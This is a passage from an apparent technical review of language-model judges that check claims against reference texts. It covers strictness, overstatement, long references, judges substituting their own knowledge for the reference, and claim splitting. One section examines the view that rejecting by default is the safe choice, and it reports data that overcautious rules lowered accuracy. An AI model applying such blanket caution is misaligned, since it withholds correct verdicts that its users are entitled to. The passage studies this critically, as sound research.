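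|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN news summaries | 2.1% | 68.5 | 58.4 | 63.0 |
| Media summaries | 14.4% | 66.4 | 57.8 | 65.8 |
| Meeting summaries | 18.8% | 79.8 | 68.6 | 79.2 |
| BBC news summaries | 49.6% | 74.5 | 71.0 | 71.9 |
| Wikipedia claims | 58.0% | 83.7 | 80.1 | 83.0 |

Using both routes gave the best score on every dataset. Oomen and colleagues conclude that the system does better because it reasons where reasoning is needed. If so, removing the reasoning route should lower the score most where inferential claims are common. Instead, the score fell by about 10 points on the CNN summaries, where only one claim in 50 was inferential, and by less than 4 on the Wikipedia claims, where more than half were. Those few CNN claims may have included many of the errors, or something else may have differed between the runs. Either way, the results are weak evidence that the separation itself improves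 verdicts on inferred claims.

The written steps show a reviewer which missing fact led to a rejection. For a claim about SriLankan Airlines' fleet, they show that the text confirmed the end of the airline's air taxi service but did not establish that all its current aircraft were Airbuses. The reviewer can then decide whether that fact was really missing. However, this method needs several model calls for each claim, and a claim sorted into the wrong group gets the wrong kind of check.

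### From "not mentioned" to "false"

A judge may also correctly notice that the reference doesn't mention something, then wrongly conclude that the claim is untrue. Language models make the same mistake when they write. In RAGTruth, 1,642 of the hallucinated passages came from a blank field in a business's record. Where the record had no entry for reservations, for example, a model might write that the restaurant doesn't take them. Blank fields accounted for 209 of the 354 hallucinated passages in GPT-4's business descriptions.

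Saeed and Razniewski wrote a rule against this into the prompt for *LLMpedia*. It tells the judge that "Absence of evidence is NOT evidence of absence", and that only an explicit statement incompatible with the claim can refute it. Three solved examples follow:

| Claim | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The school was founded in 1920. | The school was founded in 1850. | Refuted |
| The school was founded in 1920. | The school is in Paris and offers art programmes. | Insufficient |
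| The Bauhaus influenced the curriculum. | There is no mention of the Bauhaus or of influences on the curriculum. | Insufficient |

A program then searched each "refuted" verdict's explanation for phrases such as "does not mention", and changed the verdict to "insufficient" if it found one. This affected 2.3% of the "refuted" verdicts, so the judge sometimes broke the rule despite the examples. The figure doesn't measure how well the rule works, because that would require a comparison with the same prompt without the rule. The search can also change a correct verdict, as with the explanation "The text does not mention 1920 and gives 1850 instead", which describes a real contradiction.

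"Refuted" remained the least reliable verdict. A person who reviewed 99 verdicts based on Wikipedia agreed with 81.8% of the "refuted" ones, 87.9% of the "supported" ones and 93.9% of the "insufficient" ones. The 81.8% figure would mean that 27 of the 33 "refuted" verdicts were right, but the study reports 24.

In a check with two labels, the verdict is the same whether the evidence contradicts a claim or doesn't address it, so confusing the two has no effect. The rule also does little to help the judge recognize supported claims. The prompt allows the judge to accept a claim that "follows directly" from the evidence, but none of the three examples shows such a claim, so a judge that imitates them learns only when to answer "insufficient". A fourth example like the 1970 claim would show it how to make a deduction.

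### Is strict rejection the safe choice?

One could argue that wrongly rejecting a claim matters little, because somebody can check it again, whereas a wrongly accepted claim goes out marked as supported. On this view, a judge should reject anything the text doesn't state.

The argument for rejecting such claims is strong in medicine, because a doctor might act on the answer and a plausible guess about a dose or a type of patient could do harm. The judge in *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) checks whether a quotation from a clinical guideline supports a sentence in an answer to a medical question. It may not use outside knowledge, and if it can't decide between two verdicts, it has to choose the one that gives the claim less credit.

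Even this prompt includes two measures against needless rejections. The judge should use the tie-breaking rule only for true toss-ups, "not as a general bias". The prompt also includes the original question. If that question is about a pregnant patient, for instance, the judge shouldn't reject the claim just because the quotation doesn't mention pregnancy.

Strictness protects readers only when an inference might be wrong. The damage claim is a guess, so rejecting it could spare readers an error, but rejecting the reopening claim has no such benefit because the arithmetic is correct.

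Pavlíček and colleagues' system shows that indiscriminate caution can reduce accuracy. Its automatic rules could only change a verdict to "not enough information". They did no overall harm on the FEVER and FEVER 2.0 claims, but on the 100 AVeriTeC claims they cut the number of correct verdicts from 71 to 65. The most damaging rule required extra proof for claims about what somebody had said, and it was wrong in seven of the ten cases where it withheld a verdict. It also applied to the claim "35% of revenue goes to states", because it treated "states" as a verb. In the separate test of ten judges, which did not include this rule, the other rules removed 57 correct verdicts and corrected 22 wrong ones.

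Strictness can also hide differences between good and bad writing. On FaithBench, 49% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's summaries contained an unwanted hallucination, compared with 70% for Qwen2.5 7B. A strict count that also includes benign and questionable content gives 84% for both models. Strict counts also favour summaries that copy sentences over summaries that correctly combine them, although combining information is much of what people want from a summary.

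Finally, how carefully a reviewer rechecks flagged claims depends on how many there are. Suppose a report has 1,000 supported claims and 100 unsupported ones. A judge that wrongly rejects 15% of the supported claims and catches 90% of the unsupported ones will flag 240 claims. The reviewer will find nothing wrong with 150 of them, and after enough false alarms may start to skim the rest.

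## Why do judges accept claims that the text does not support?

Wrongly accepted claims are harder to catch than wrongly rejected ones, because a reviewer has little reason to recheck a claim that has passed. A judge may accept an unsupported claim because it closely resembles something in the text or because most of it is right. It may also do so because it makes a guess that the text doesn't justify, or because it already believes the claim. Long references seem to make some of these mistakes more likely.

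### Small changes of wording

Suppose a newspaper report about the Harrow Bridge says, "The flood damaged the bridge." The claim that the flood destroyed the bridge changes only one word, but the report doesn't support it. Other small changes can alter the meaning just as much:

| Change | Reference | Claim |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger verb | The flood damaged the bridge. | The flood destroyed the bridge. |
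| Lost hedge | The flood may have weakened a pier. | The flood weakened a pier. |
| Wider scope | The flood closed two bridges in the valley. | The flood closed every bridge in the valley. |
| Correlation turned into cause | Shop sales fell in the year the bridge closed. | The closure of the bridge reduced shop sales. |
| Swapped roles | The council sued the builder. | The builder sued the council. |

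A judge that mostly compares words could accept all five claims. The small verifier that Rao and Callison-Burch trained often made this kind of mistake on LLM-AggreFact.

Older models had the same weakness. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) introduced HANS, a test designed to expose models that rely on simple rules about sentence structure. One such rule is to accept any claim made entirely of words from the text. A model following it would accept the claim that the builder sued the council. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) notes that models could pass ordinary inference tests with rules like this.

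Few studies have tested recent models directly on changes of this kind. Chen and colleagues (not the group that studied conformal filtering) did so by having a language model edit sentences about science to claim more than their evidence supported, changing one thing at a time. Three annotators then compared the two versions of each sentence without knowing which was the original. The researchers kept 246 pairs in which most annotators agreed that the edited version overstated the evidence, and 96 pairs with harmless edits, such as a change in formatting or clause order.

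Seven judges graded the sentences, and the researchers turned the grades into verdicts. They set the cut-off for each judge so that at most 10% of the harmless edits changed its verdict. On average, these were the results:

| Edit | Edits that changed the verdict |
|---|---|
| Strengthens a quantifier, such as "some" to "all" | 44.5% |
| Extends the claim to a neighbouring subject | 44.5% |
| Drops the conditions under which an effect was seen | 37.9% |
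| Turns a single observation into a general fact | 35.8% |
| Widens the population | 29.9% |
| Adds a word such as "substantially" | 23.5% |
| Removes a hedge such as "may" | 21.0% |
| Harmless edits | 5.5% |

Making a claim more certain, such as by changing "may reduce noise" to "reduces noise", made no difference to the verdict about four times in five. All seven judges were better at noticing when an edit made a claim broader than when it made the claim more certain. The overall share of overstated edits they caught ranged from 56.1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 9.3% for Llama 4 Scout.

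All seven judges were small or medium-sized models, so the strongest current models may do better. Their task also differed slightly from a verify-claim check. They assessed whether a sentence went beyond its evidence, and Chen and colleagues regard both versions in each pair as supported in a broader sense. A verify-claim judge should still reject "reduces noise" if the reference has only "may reduce noise", because the first doesn't follow from the second. The edits didn't include swapped roles or false causes, so the study gives no rates for those.

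*Beyond Verdicts* (Ghafoor, Manzoor and Hou, 2026) used 84 real examples of overstatement, each a false or misleading health claim that cited a genuine study. Experts at the fact-checking site Health Feedback had already explained how each claim misrepresented its study. The faults that people and models described most often were leaving out relevant evidence, oversimplifying causes and generalising too quickly.

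The models could call a claim correct, incorrect or impossible to decide, and the last two count as rejections in a verify-claim check. The table gives the share of these misleading claims that each model called correct. When the models saw a study, they had a detailed fact-checking prompt:

| Model | No study | Selected passages | Full study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | 4.8% | 19.8% | 23.8% |
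| GPT-5 | 7.5% | 19.1% | 15.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8.7% | 18.3% | 15.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12.7% | 26.6% | 38.6% |

All four models accepted more of the misleading claims when they could read the study. With a shorter prompt, Claude Opus 4.7 accepted 48.8% of these claims after seeing selected passages. One explanation is that the models found real results in the study that resembled the claim and didn't notice where the claim went further. Claude Opus 4.7 gave the same verdict in all three runs on the full studies, so its mistakes there weren't random.

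The comparison isn't a clean test of that explanation, because the models had a different prompt when they saw no study. They may also have remembered that fact-checkers had debunked some of these claims, since the reviews are public. Ghafoor and colleagues tested no true claims, so a model that rejected everything would have scored perfectly. The results show that models can accept a misleading claim even when given the evidence, but not how well they distinguish true claims from misleading ones.

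### One unsupported detail

A claim can match the text closely and still contain one detail the text doesn't support. One example is the claim that the Harrow Bridge opened in 1931 and carries road traffic.

*Verifiable by Construction* suggests that, in one medical setting, the great majority of claims that lack full support are still partly supported. Fourteen models answered 222 questions using clinical guidelines on heart disease risk and diabetes, and had to back each claim with an exact quotation. A judge, DeepSeek V4 Flash, decided whether the quotations supported the whole claim. Of the 7,049 claims with at least one accurate quotation, the judge found 3,902 fully supported, 3,027 partly supported, 118 unsupported and 2 contradicted.

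It sorted the 3,145 partly supported and unsupported claims by what had gone wrong:

| Problem | What the claim does | Claims |
|---|---|---|
| Unsupported addition | Adds a detail missing from the quotation | 2,725 |
| Strength inflation | Makes a recommendation stronger | 293 |
| Scope inflation | Applies a statement to too many people | 115 |
| Causal upgrade | Presents an association as a cause | 12 |

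In one case, the claim was that a patient should be told about taking low-dose aspirin from the 12th week of pregnancy to reduce the risk of preeclampsia, a dangerous complication. The quotation gave the same dose and purpose but no starting week. A judge could easily overlook this omission because the rest matches almost perfectly, but a doctor would need to know when to start the aspirin.

These figures describe mistakes that the judge caught in the claims the models wrote. A judge that accepted partial support would have missed many of them. For Claude Opus 5, the quotations fully supported 37.8% of the claims that had them and at least partly supported 99.7%, so such a judge would have passed nearly all of those claims.

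Many of the added details had support elsewhere in the guidelines. The supported share of all Claude Opus 5's claims rose from 37.1% to 85.1% when a model searched the sections that Claude Opus 5 had read. But a judge given only the quotation should reject a claim that adds details to it.

Two people checked 70 of DeepSeek V4 Flash's verdicts and mostly agreed with them (kappa 0.86 and 0.81). The count for strength inflation may still be too low, because the same model detected only 14.0% of the edits that made a claim sound stronger or more certain when it was one of the seven judges in the study by Chen and colleagues.

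Some developers give the judge a separate label for these cases. *Ref Verifier* (Mocan, Angermeir and Kreitz, 2026) describes a tool that checks whether the papers cited in a manuscript support its sentences. The tool's judge, GPT-5.6 Terra, can answer "Partially Supported" when a sentence slightly overstates its source. The test benchmarks had no such label, so the researchers scored the judge twice, first counting "Partially Supported" as supported and then as not enough information.

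On a benchmark of citations in biomedical papers, the judge's accuracy was 72% when "Partially Supported" counted as supported and 32% when it did not. So for at least 40% of the claims, the benchmark's label was "supported" and the judge's was "Partially Supported". In a separate test on eight manuscripts, the judge also gave "Partially Supported" to 25 of the 118 claims that a person had marked as supported.

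A judge that has a middle label between "supported" and "unsupported" can therefore be too cautious rather than too lenient. Developers who later count that label as "supported" will let some overstated claims through, and those who count it as "unsupported" will reject many claims that people would accept.

### VeriTrail and long references

Unsupported details are probably harder to notice when the reference is a whole book. Metropolitansky and Larson (2025) tested judges on very long texts and built VeriTrail, a system that checks claims against them. VeriTrail is for text that a language model produces in several stages, each of which can introduce mistakes. For example, to summarise a book, a model may summarise short sections, combine those summaries in groups, and then combine the results into one summary.

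VeriTrail works backward from the final text to the original:

1. It extracts claims from the final text and splits complex ones into smaller parts. The parts help it look for evidence, but it gives a verdict only on the whole claim.
2. It divides the texts used to write the final version into numbered sentences. A language model picks the sentences that strongly imply that the claim, or part of it, is true or false, and summarises them.
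3. A language model reads this evidence and labels the claim "Fully Supported", "Not Fully Supported" or "Inconclusive". If the evidence comes from the original source, the model reads the full passage instead of the summary. If step 2 finds no evidence, the label is "Not Fully Supported".
4. VeriTrail moves back one stage. After a "Fully Supported" or "Inconclusive" verdict, it follows only the texts that contained evidence. After "Not Fully Supported", it widens the search to the sources of every text it has just checked, in case it missed something.
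5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 until it reaches the original source, runs out of texts to check, or gets a set number of "Not Fully Supported" verdicts in a row. This number is called *q*.

For example, the final summary of a book-length history of the Harrow Bridge might say that a flood destroyed the bridge. VeriTrail first checks the group summaries, finds one that says the same, and labels the claim supported. It then checks the section summary that the group summary was based on, which says only that the flood damaged the bridge, and labels the claim not fully supported. It stops there if *q* is 1, but goes on to check the book itself if *q* is 3. If the book doesn't support the claim either, VeriTrail reports that the mistake probably entered in the group summary.

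Metropolitansky and Larson created two datasets for their tests. One of them, FABLES+, has 734 claims from summaries of 22 books written by GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. The books average about 118,000 tokens each. Metropolitansky and Larson reused the judgments of people who had read the books for 48% of the claims and labelled the rest themselves. About 14% of the claims were unsupported.

DiverseSumm+ has 560 claims from answers to 20 questions about the news. The source is 1,479 articles, about 1.19 million tokens in total. A system called GraphRAG wrote the answers by extracting people, things and relationships from the articles, summarising groups of them, and combining the summaries. Four hired annotators and one of the researchers labelled the claims. Roughly a quarter of the claims in the main test were unsupported.

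The table gives the percentage of supported claims that each method accepted, the percentage of unsupported claims that it rejected, and its macro F1. VeriTrail used GPT-4o in these tests.

| Method | Books: supported, accepted | Books: unsupported, rejected | Books: macro F1 | News: supported, accepted | News: unsupported, rejected | News: macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VeriTrail, *q* = 1 | 82.8 | 86.5 | 74.0 | 76.2 | 89.8 | 76.6 |
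| VeriTrail, *q* = 3 | 96.4 | 70.8 | 84.5 | 96.7 | 55.9 | 79.5 |
| GPT-4o with 15 retrieved passages | 83.3 | 69.8 | 69.6 | 90.5 | 57.5 | 75.1 |
| MiniCheck 7B | 77.7 | 60.4 | 62.2 | 95.4 | 43.3 | 72.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, all the text | 90.3 | 31.2 | 61.1 | 45.1 | 70.1 | 49.8 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini, as much text as fits | 98.7 | 17.7 | 60.7 | 93.8 | 29.1 | 62.9 |
| AlignScore | 73.6 | 61.5 | 59.6 | 70.3 | 55.1 | 60.4 |
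| INFUSE | 36.8 | 82.3 | 40.5 | 0.3 | 100.0 | 20.0 |

AlignScore and INFUSE are small trained models. AlignScore compares the claim with short chunks of the text, and INFUSE compares it with a set of selected sentences.

With a whole book as the reference, GPT-4.1 Mini accepted almost every supported claim but rejected only 17 of the 96 unsupported ones (17.7%). VeriTrail, with *q* set to 3, rejected 68. Overall accuracy would have hidden this problem, because GPT-4.1 Mini was right on about 88% of the book claims, and a judge that accepted every claim would have been right on about 86%.

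VeriTrail's results depend heavily on *q*. When *q* is 1, VeriTrail rejects a claim after one negative verdict, even if it missed the evidence at that stage. Raising *q* to 3 gives it more chances to find the evidence, but also more chances to accept a claim by mistake. On the news claims, this change increased the share of supported claims it accepted from 76.2% to 96.7%, but cut the share of unsupported claims it rejected from 89.8% to 55.9%. With *q* at 3, it rejected slightly fewer unsupported claims than GPT-4o did with 15 retrieved passages.

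Length is part of the reason that GPT-4.1 Mini accepted so much, but the table can't show how large a part. VeriTrail used a different and larger model, and it also divided the work into steps. A fairer comparison keeps the model the same and changes only the amount of text. Metropolitansky and Larson did this with GPT-4o on a subset of the claims, giving it 5, 15 or 25 retrieved passages:

| Passages | Books: supported, accepted | Books: unsupported, rejected | News: supported, accepted | News: unsupported, rejected |
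|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 71.7% | 61.3% | 87.4% | 54.5% |
| 15 | 81.0% | 64.5% | 92.6% | 47.7% |
| 25 | 78.8% | 61.3% | 93.3% | 40.9% |

As the text grew longer, GPT-4o accepted more of the news claims, both supported and unsupported. A longer text has more passages that resemble part of a claim, which may make a false match more likely. But on the book claims, extra passages had little effect on how many unsupported claims GPT-4o caught. Both groups are small, and the drop in unsupported news claims caught comes from only about six verdicts.

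Longer text can also cause false rejections. On both datasets, VeriTrail accepted fewer supported claims when it searched 320 sentences at once than when it searched 40, probably because it missed evidence in the longer input. The share of unsupported claims it rejected did not fall. Length therefore seems to have different effects depending on whether the model is searching for evidence or judging a claim against the whole text at once.

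Much of VeriTrail's advantage seems to come from choosing the evidence carefully. Replacing the language model in step 2 with an ordinary similarity search made the results worse on both datasets. On the book dataset, this version had a lower macro F1 than a simple search of the original text, even though it still traced claims through the stages.

### Guesses and overlooked details

Metropolitansky and Larson also read 120 of VeriTrail's mistakes, 60 from each dataset, to find the causes. Half were unsupported claims that VeriTrail accepted. They call these "false negatives", but they are false positives in the terms used here.

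The judge accepted unsupported claims for two main reasons. One was that it made inferences the text didn't justify. For example, a claim in a book summary said that a character called Charlie was eager to reunite with her husband, Harry. The judge found good evidence that she wanted to see Harry again. It acknowledged that Harry wasn't described as her husband in the text, but inferred this from her excitement. People also look forward to seeing friends, brothers and colleagues, so her excitement doesn't establish that they were married.

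The other main cause was treating support for part of a claim as support for all of it. For example, one claim was that NATO and its member states had supplied weapons to Ukraine, but the evidence covered the member states and not NATO as an organisation. The judge noted this difference in its explanation and still accepted the whole claim.

In both cases, the judge identified the missing fact but then treated it as implied and gave the wrong verdict. VeriTrail's rule allows strong implications, which may have made this easier, but its definition also requires support for every part of the claim. A verdict is worth checking if the judge's explanation contains a phrase like "the text does not state this, but", because the judge may have guessed instead of relying on evidence.

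The damage claim about the Harrow Bridge is a milder example of this problem because some standards allow it. The claim about Charlie's husband has weaker support because the evidence fits several other relationships about equally well. A judge that accepts one of these guesses won't necessarily accept the other, but a prompt that encourages it to fill gaps may lead it to accept both.

The other 60 mistakes were supported claims that VeriTrail had rejected, and their causes were more varied. One claim was that Nike's unit sales of clothing in North America had fallen by a high single-digit percentage. VeriTrail made the mistake while collecting evidence, when it found the sentence about the fall but missed the heading several lines earlier that named the region. The judge was then correct that its evidence didn't mention North America.

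The judge also rejected the claim that the novel *Weyward* tells the connected stories of three women. It found all three stories but missed the links between them, which are subtle and spread through the book. The researchers found this kind of mistake only in the book dataset. News articles are mostly self-contained, so the evidence for a claim is more often in one place.

The study doesn't report how many mistakes each cause produced, and the researchers chose equal numbers of wrong acceptances and wrong rejections. The examples therefore show how VeriTrail fails but not how often each failure occurs.

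### When the judge already knows the answer

Judges sometimes accept an unsupported claim because they use background knowledge in place of evidence from the text. In one of VeriTrail's news cases, the claim was that NVIDIA works with other technology giants. The articles described partnerships with Google's cloud business and Oracle but did not call either company a technology giant. The judge filled in that description from background knowledge and accepted the claim.

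Metropolitansky and Larson count this as a mistake, but that is debatable. The text mentions the partnerships, and the judge added only a common description of two famous companies, which a rule that allows bridging knowledge might permit. The verdict would clearly be wrong if the text had not mentioned the partnerships and the judge had supplied them from memory too.

*Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks* (McKenna et al., 2023) found that language models tended to say familiar statements followed from a text even when the text did not support them. For example, a model might accept "Paris is the capital of France" even when the reference is the library notice.

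Knowledge can cause the opposite mistake too. Suppose a faulty guidebook says that Lyon is the capital of France, and the claim is the same. A verify-claim judge should accept it, but a judge that relies on its own knowledge will reject it. The two mistakes occur in opposite situations:

| | The judge believes the claim | The judge doesn't believe the claim |
|---|---|---|
| **The reference supports it** | Knowledge and text agree | Risk of a false negative |
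| **The reference doesn't support it** | Risk of a false positive | Knowledge and text agree |

*Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tests what happens when the reference contradicts what a judge model learned in training. Thirteen models received a question, a reference answer and a second answer, and had to decide whether the second answer was correct according to the reference. Grading answers differs from checking claims, but both require the judge to rely on the text it is given.

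The researchers then replaced the correct reference with a wrong one. For a question about the best goalkeeper, for instance, they changed the reference from Gianluigi Buffon to Joyce John II, who isn't a footballer. The judge should now accept "Joyce John II" and reject "Gianluigi Buffon." Half the answers in each test matched the reference.

These are some of the accuracy figures on SciQ, a collection of science questions, when the researchers swapped in an answer to another question:

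| Judge | Original reference | Swapped reference |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 49.8% |
| Qwen3 30B | 98.6% | 49.3% |
| Qwen3 30B, reasoning version | 99.0% | 85.2% |
| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 95.3% |

GPT-4o scored about 50%, the same as a judge that rejected every answer. Across the study, accuracy fell most on answers that matched the swapped reference, so most of the judges' errors were false rejections. The judges rejected answers that agreed with the reference because those answers contradicted the models' existing knowledge.

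Two further tests support this explanation. In one, the researchers replaced the reference with a wrong answer that the judge itself had given. The drop in accuracy almost disappeared, so the judges could follow a changed reference when it matched their own answer. In the other, swapping in the name of a very famous person caused more errors than swapping in that of an obscure person, perhaps because the models had stronger beliefs about famous people.

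Larger models weren't always better at following the reference. Qwen2.5 32B had a larger drop than the 7B version on a set of questions from search engine users. A comparison of the two versions of Qwen3 30B suggests that reasoning before answering helps, but the reasoning version still lost almost 14 points on SciQ. GPT-5 lost no more than 2.8 points on any of the four question sets.

*Task Matters* (2025) also found cases where GPT-4o leaned toward its own knowledge when it compared answers with a reference. It argues, based on other tests of GPT-5.2, that the problem could be worse in stronger models. Lee and colleagues' direct results for GPT-5 suggest the opposite and are better evidence about judging, though they cover only short factual answers, not long documents.

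What a judge already knows may sometimes help it reject claims it should reject. The models that Ghafoor and colleagues tested accepted the fewest misleading health claims when they had no study to read, possibly because they remembered the fact-checks. In a verify-claim check, a rejection based on memory is correct only by luck, because the same judge could accept an equally unsupported claim that happened to be true.

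Developers can miss these mistakes if they test a judge only on invented material. The Harrow Bridge is invented, so no model has training data about it, and a judge's verdicts on the bridge can't show whether it would ignore a text about Paris and rely on its training instead. A test for this problem needs true claims that the reference doesn't support and false claims that it does.

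## What can go wrong before the judge sees the claim?

A judge sees only the claim and the passage that a program gives it. If an earlier step has altered the claim or fetched the wrong passage, the judge's verdict can be correct for the input it received but wrong about the original text.

Suppose a chatbot's answer about the Harrow Bridge includes the sentence "The council kept lorries off it until 1975 because engineers had found a weak pier." The reference is a long town history that supports all of this. The council let cars back onto the bridge in 1970 but banned lorries for five more years. A typical system splits the sentence into claims, adds any context they need, searches the history for a relevant passage, and gives the claim and the passage to the judge. Each stage can go wrong:

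| Stage | Error | What the judge receives | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting | A detail changes | "The council kept traffic off it until 1975." | False, which is correct for this claim |
| Adding context | The program adds a wrong date | "The council kept lorries off the Harrow Bridge, which opened in 1913, until 1975." | False, which is correct for this claim |
| Finding the passage | The search returns the chapter on the flood | The right claim and a passage that doesn't mention lorries | False, which is correct for this passage |
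| Checking | The judge doesn't connect "lorries" with "goods vehicles" | The right claim and the right passage | False, which is a mistake |

All four verdicts are wrong about the chatbot's sentence, but a better judge would correct only the last one.

Bad preparation can also hide a false statement. Suppose the chatbot had said that noise complaints led to the lorry ban, but the history mentions the complaints without connecting them to the ban. A program might split the sentence into "The council kept lorries off the bridge until 1975" and "Residents complained about noise". The judge would rightly accept both, and nobody would check whether the complaints led to the ban. Hu, Long and Wang (2024), in *Decomposition Dilemmas*, inspected cases where splitting had turned a correct result into a wrong one. They found lost relationships like this one, as well as vague references, needless fragments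 and changed meanings.

### How splitting changes a score

The way a program splits a text into claims affects the text's score, even if every verdict is correct. Take the sentence "Charles Babbage was a French mathematician, philosopher, and food critic." Babbage was English and not a food critic. If the claims are "Babbage was a French mathematician" and "Babbage was a philosopher and food critic", both are false and the sentence scores 0%. If the program makes separate claims that he was French, a mathematician, a philosopher, and a food critic, two of the four are true and the sentence scores 50%.

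The example comes from Wanner, Ebner and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition*, who measured the effect on 6,000 biographies by 12 language models. They kept the biographies and the judge the same and changed only the splitting method. These are four of the results, averaged over the 12 models:

| Splitting method | Claims per biography | Claims that match the original sentence | Claims that Wikipedia supports |
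|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt from WiCE, a dataset of Wikipedia claims | 20.2 | 98.1% | 33.0% |
| FActScore's prompt | 32.6 | 97.2% | 35.3% |
| Prompt with very finely split examples | 43.5 | 96.0% | 33.0% |
| PredPatt, a tool that analyses grammar | 33.2 | 86.0% | 24.1% |

The three prompts produced very different numbers of claims but similar scores. Most of the variation in scores came from PredPatt, which often distorted the text, for instance by turning "civil rights" into "Rights are civil". PredPatt also changed which model looked more accurate. ChatGPT's biographies scored 36.8% with PredPatt and GPT-4's scored 35.6%, while GPT-4 led by about 3 or 4 points with every other method.

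One precaution is to check each claim against the sentence it came from before checking it against the reference. When Wanner and colleagues removed the claims that failed the first check, average scores rose by 2.5 to 4.2 points, so some of the apparent errors in the biographies came from splitting the text into claims.

### Testing the claims themselves

A method can also fail by leaving things out. Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, therefore test whether the claims follow from the sentence and also how much of the sentence they cover. They used these tests to compare their own method, Claimify, with others on 396 answers from Microsoft Copilot:

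| Method | Claims that follow from the text | Checkable details covered | Uncheckable details left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claimify | 99.0% | 87.6% | 88.8% |
| VERISCORE | 99.2% | 56.1% | 96.9% |
| SAFE | 96.6% | 87.4% | 26.2% |
| DnD, which splits and adds context in one step | 89.1% | 92.2% | 19.5% |

VERISCORE's claims almost always followed from the text, but they left out 44% of the checkable details, so the judge never saw any errors in those details. DnD missed the fewest details, but about one in nine of its claims didn't follow from the text. Claimify best balanced covering the details with making claims that followed from the text, in a test that its developers designed and GPT-4o mostly graded. Two researchers also checked whether 80 of the claims followed from the text, and they disagreed with GPT-4o on only five.

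Claimify first removes anything nobody could check, then looks for ambiguity, and then splits the sentence into claims. For example, "AI has advanced renewable energy and sustainable agriculture at Company A and Company B" could mean that both companies made progress in both fields or that each made progress in one. If the surrounding text wouldn't lead most readers to the same interpretation, Claimify drops the whole sentence, including any clear parts. This avoids checking a claim the writer never made, but leaves some real claims unchecked.

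### When splitting helps

Hu and colleagues tested whether splitting makes the final verdict more accurate. They used single claims from Wikipedia and longer answers from ChatGPT, and combined the verdicts on the parts into one verdict on the whole text. The table gives balanced accuracy, for which guessing scores about 50%:

| Text | Judge | No splitting | VERISCORE's method | FActScore's method |
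|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia claims | AlignScore | 54.8 | 52.2 | 56.9 |
| Wikipedia claims | MiniCheck 7B | 80.0 | 74.7 | 71.1 |
| ChatGPT answers | MiniCheck 7B | 56.8 | 59.0 | 56.3 |
| ChatGPT answers | GPT-4o-mini | 65.3 | 67.3 | 57.9 |

Hu and colleagues conclude that splitting tends to help weak judges and long texts, and to hurt strong judges and short texts. The pattern isn't perfect, because GPT-4o-mini gained 2 points with one method and lost more than 7 with the other.

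They explain the pattern as a trade-off. Shorter claims are easier to judge, but splitting can introduce errors, and each new claim needs its own search:

accuracy without splitting = A(whole) × (1 − e)

accuracy with splitting = A(part) × (1 − s) × (1 − r)

Here A is the judge's accuracy on a text of that length, e is the chance that one search fails, s is the chance that splitting causes an error, and r is the combined chance of error from all the searches. Suppose each search fails 5% of the time, splitting produces four claims, and s is 3%. Then r is 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19%. If a strong judge is right on 85% of whole texts and 95% of parts, splitting lowers overall accuracy from 81% to 75%. If a weaker judge is right on 65% of whole texts and 85% of parts, splitting raises overall accuracy from 62% to 67%.

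Hu and colleagues did not measure s and r separately. The formula also includes the judge's accuracy only once, although the judge has to check every part, so the formula may make splitting look better than it is.

In a further experiment, the researchers joined up to nine sentences into one text and had GPT-4o split each text into a fixed number of claims. For single sentences, F1 fell from 0.94 without splitting to 0.85 with nine claims. For nine-sentence texts, it rose from 0.62 without splitting to 0.73 with six claims, then fell back to 0.62 with nine.

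Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues (2026), in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification*, trained a small model to split texts into claims that suit the judge, MiniCheck 7B. The model produced an average of 8.1 claims per text and led to a macro F1 of 71.8. FActScore's method produced 22.9 claims per text and scored 65.5, while DyDecomp produced 1.7 and scored about 66, so splitting too much was about as bad as splitting too little. VERISCORE's prompt produced 8.3 claims per text and scored 69.8 without special training, so a good prompt seems to provide much of the gain.

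### Pronouns and missing qualifiers

Splitting often separates a claim from the words that give it meaning. The judge can't check "He was a director" without knowing who "he" is. A missing qualifier is harder to notice because the claim still looks complete. In one of Metropolitansky and Larson's examples, a sentence about John Smith's support for government regulations during a podcast about electric vehicles becomes the claim "John Smith supports government regulations". A search might then find that Smith opposes healthcare regulation, and the judge would reject a claim that the original sentence didn't contain.

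To see how often this matters, the researchers had GPT-4o write the fullest version of each claim, searched for evidence for both versions, and compared the verdicts. The verdicts differed for 11.5% to 13.5% of claims, depending on the splitting method and search engine. Some of these differences may be noise, since two searches for the same claim could also lead to different verdicts.

Sometimes the verdict is right but the evidence is about something else. Metropolitansky and Larson imagine a sentence that calls Stephen Miller, an adviser to President Trump, the architect of Trump's immigration policies. If the claim is only "Miller has been described as an architect", a search might find a John Miller who designs buildings. The judge would correctly accept the claim, and the original sentence is true, but the evidence would not support that sentence. In 7.0% to 9.8% of cases, the short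 and full versions of a claim both passed even though the evidence for the short version did not support the full one.

### When the added context needs checking too

The obvious remedy is to rewrite each claim so that it makes sense alone, but any information this adds becomes part of the claim. *DNDSCORE* (Wanner, Van Durme and Dredze, 2024) gives the example of a biography that wrongly calls Quentin Tarantino an influential director in 1930s cinema. A program might extract "He was a director" from the biography and rewrite it as "Quentin Tarantino was an influential 1930s director". The judge should reject the new claim, so the true statement that Tarantino is a director gets no credit.

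The judge can also accept a wrong addition. In another example from the same paper, the program expanded a claim about Prince Daniel of Sweden by calling him a sibling of Prince Carl Philip. He is actually Carl Philip's brother-in-law, but the judge accepted the claim.

Rewriting the claims after splitting raised the average score on biographies by the same 12 models from 33.0% to 46.0%. Many of the newly accepted claims had contained pronouns, which suggests that the judge had rejected them because they didn't name the person they were about.

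DNDSCORE gives the judge the short claim to check and the longer version only as background, which is meant to provide context without the confusion. Scores rose again, to as much as 61.5% when the program rewrote whole sentences before splitting them.

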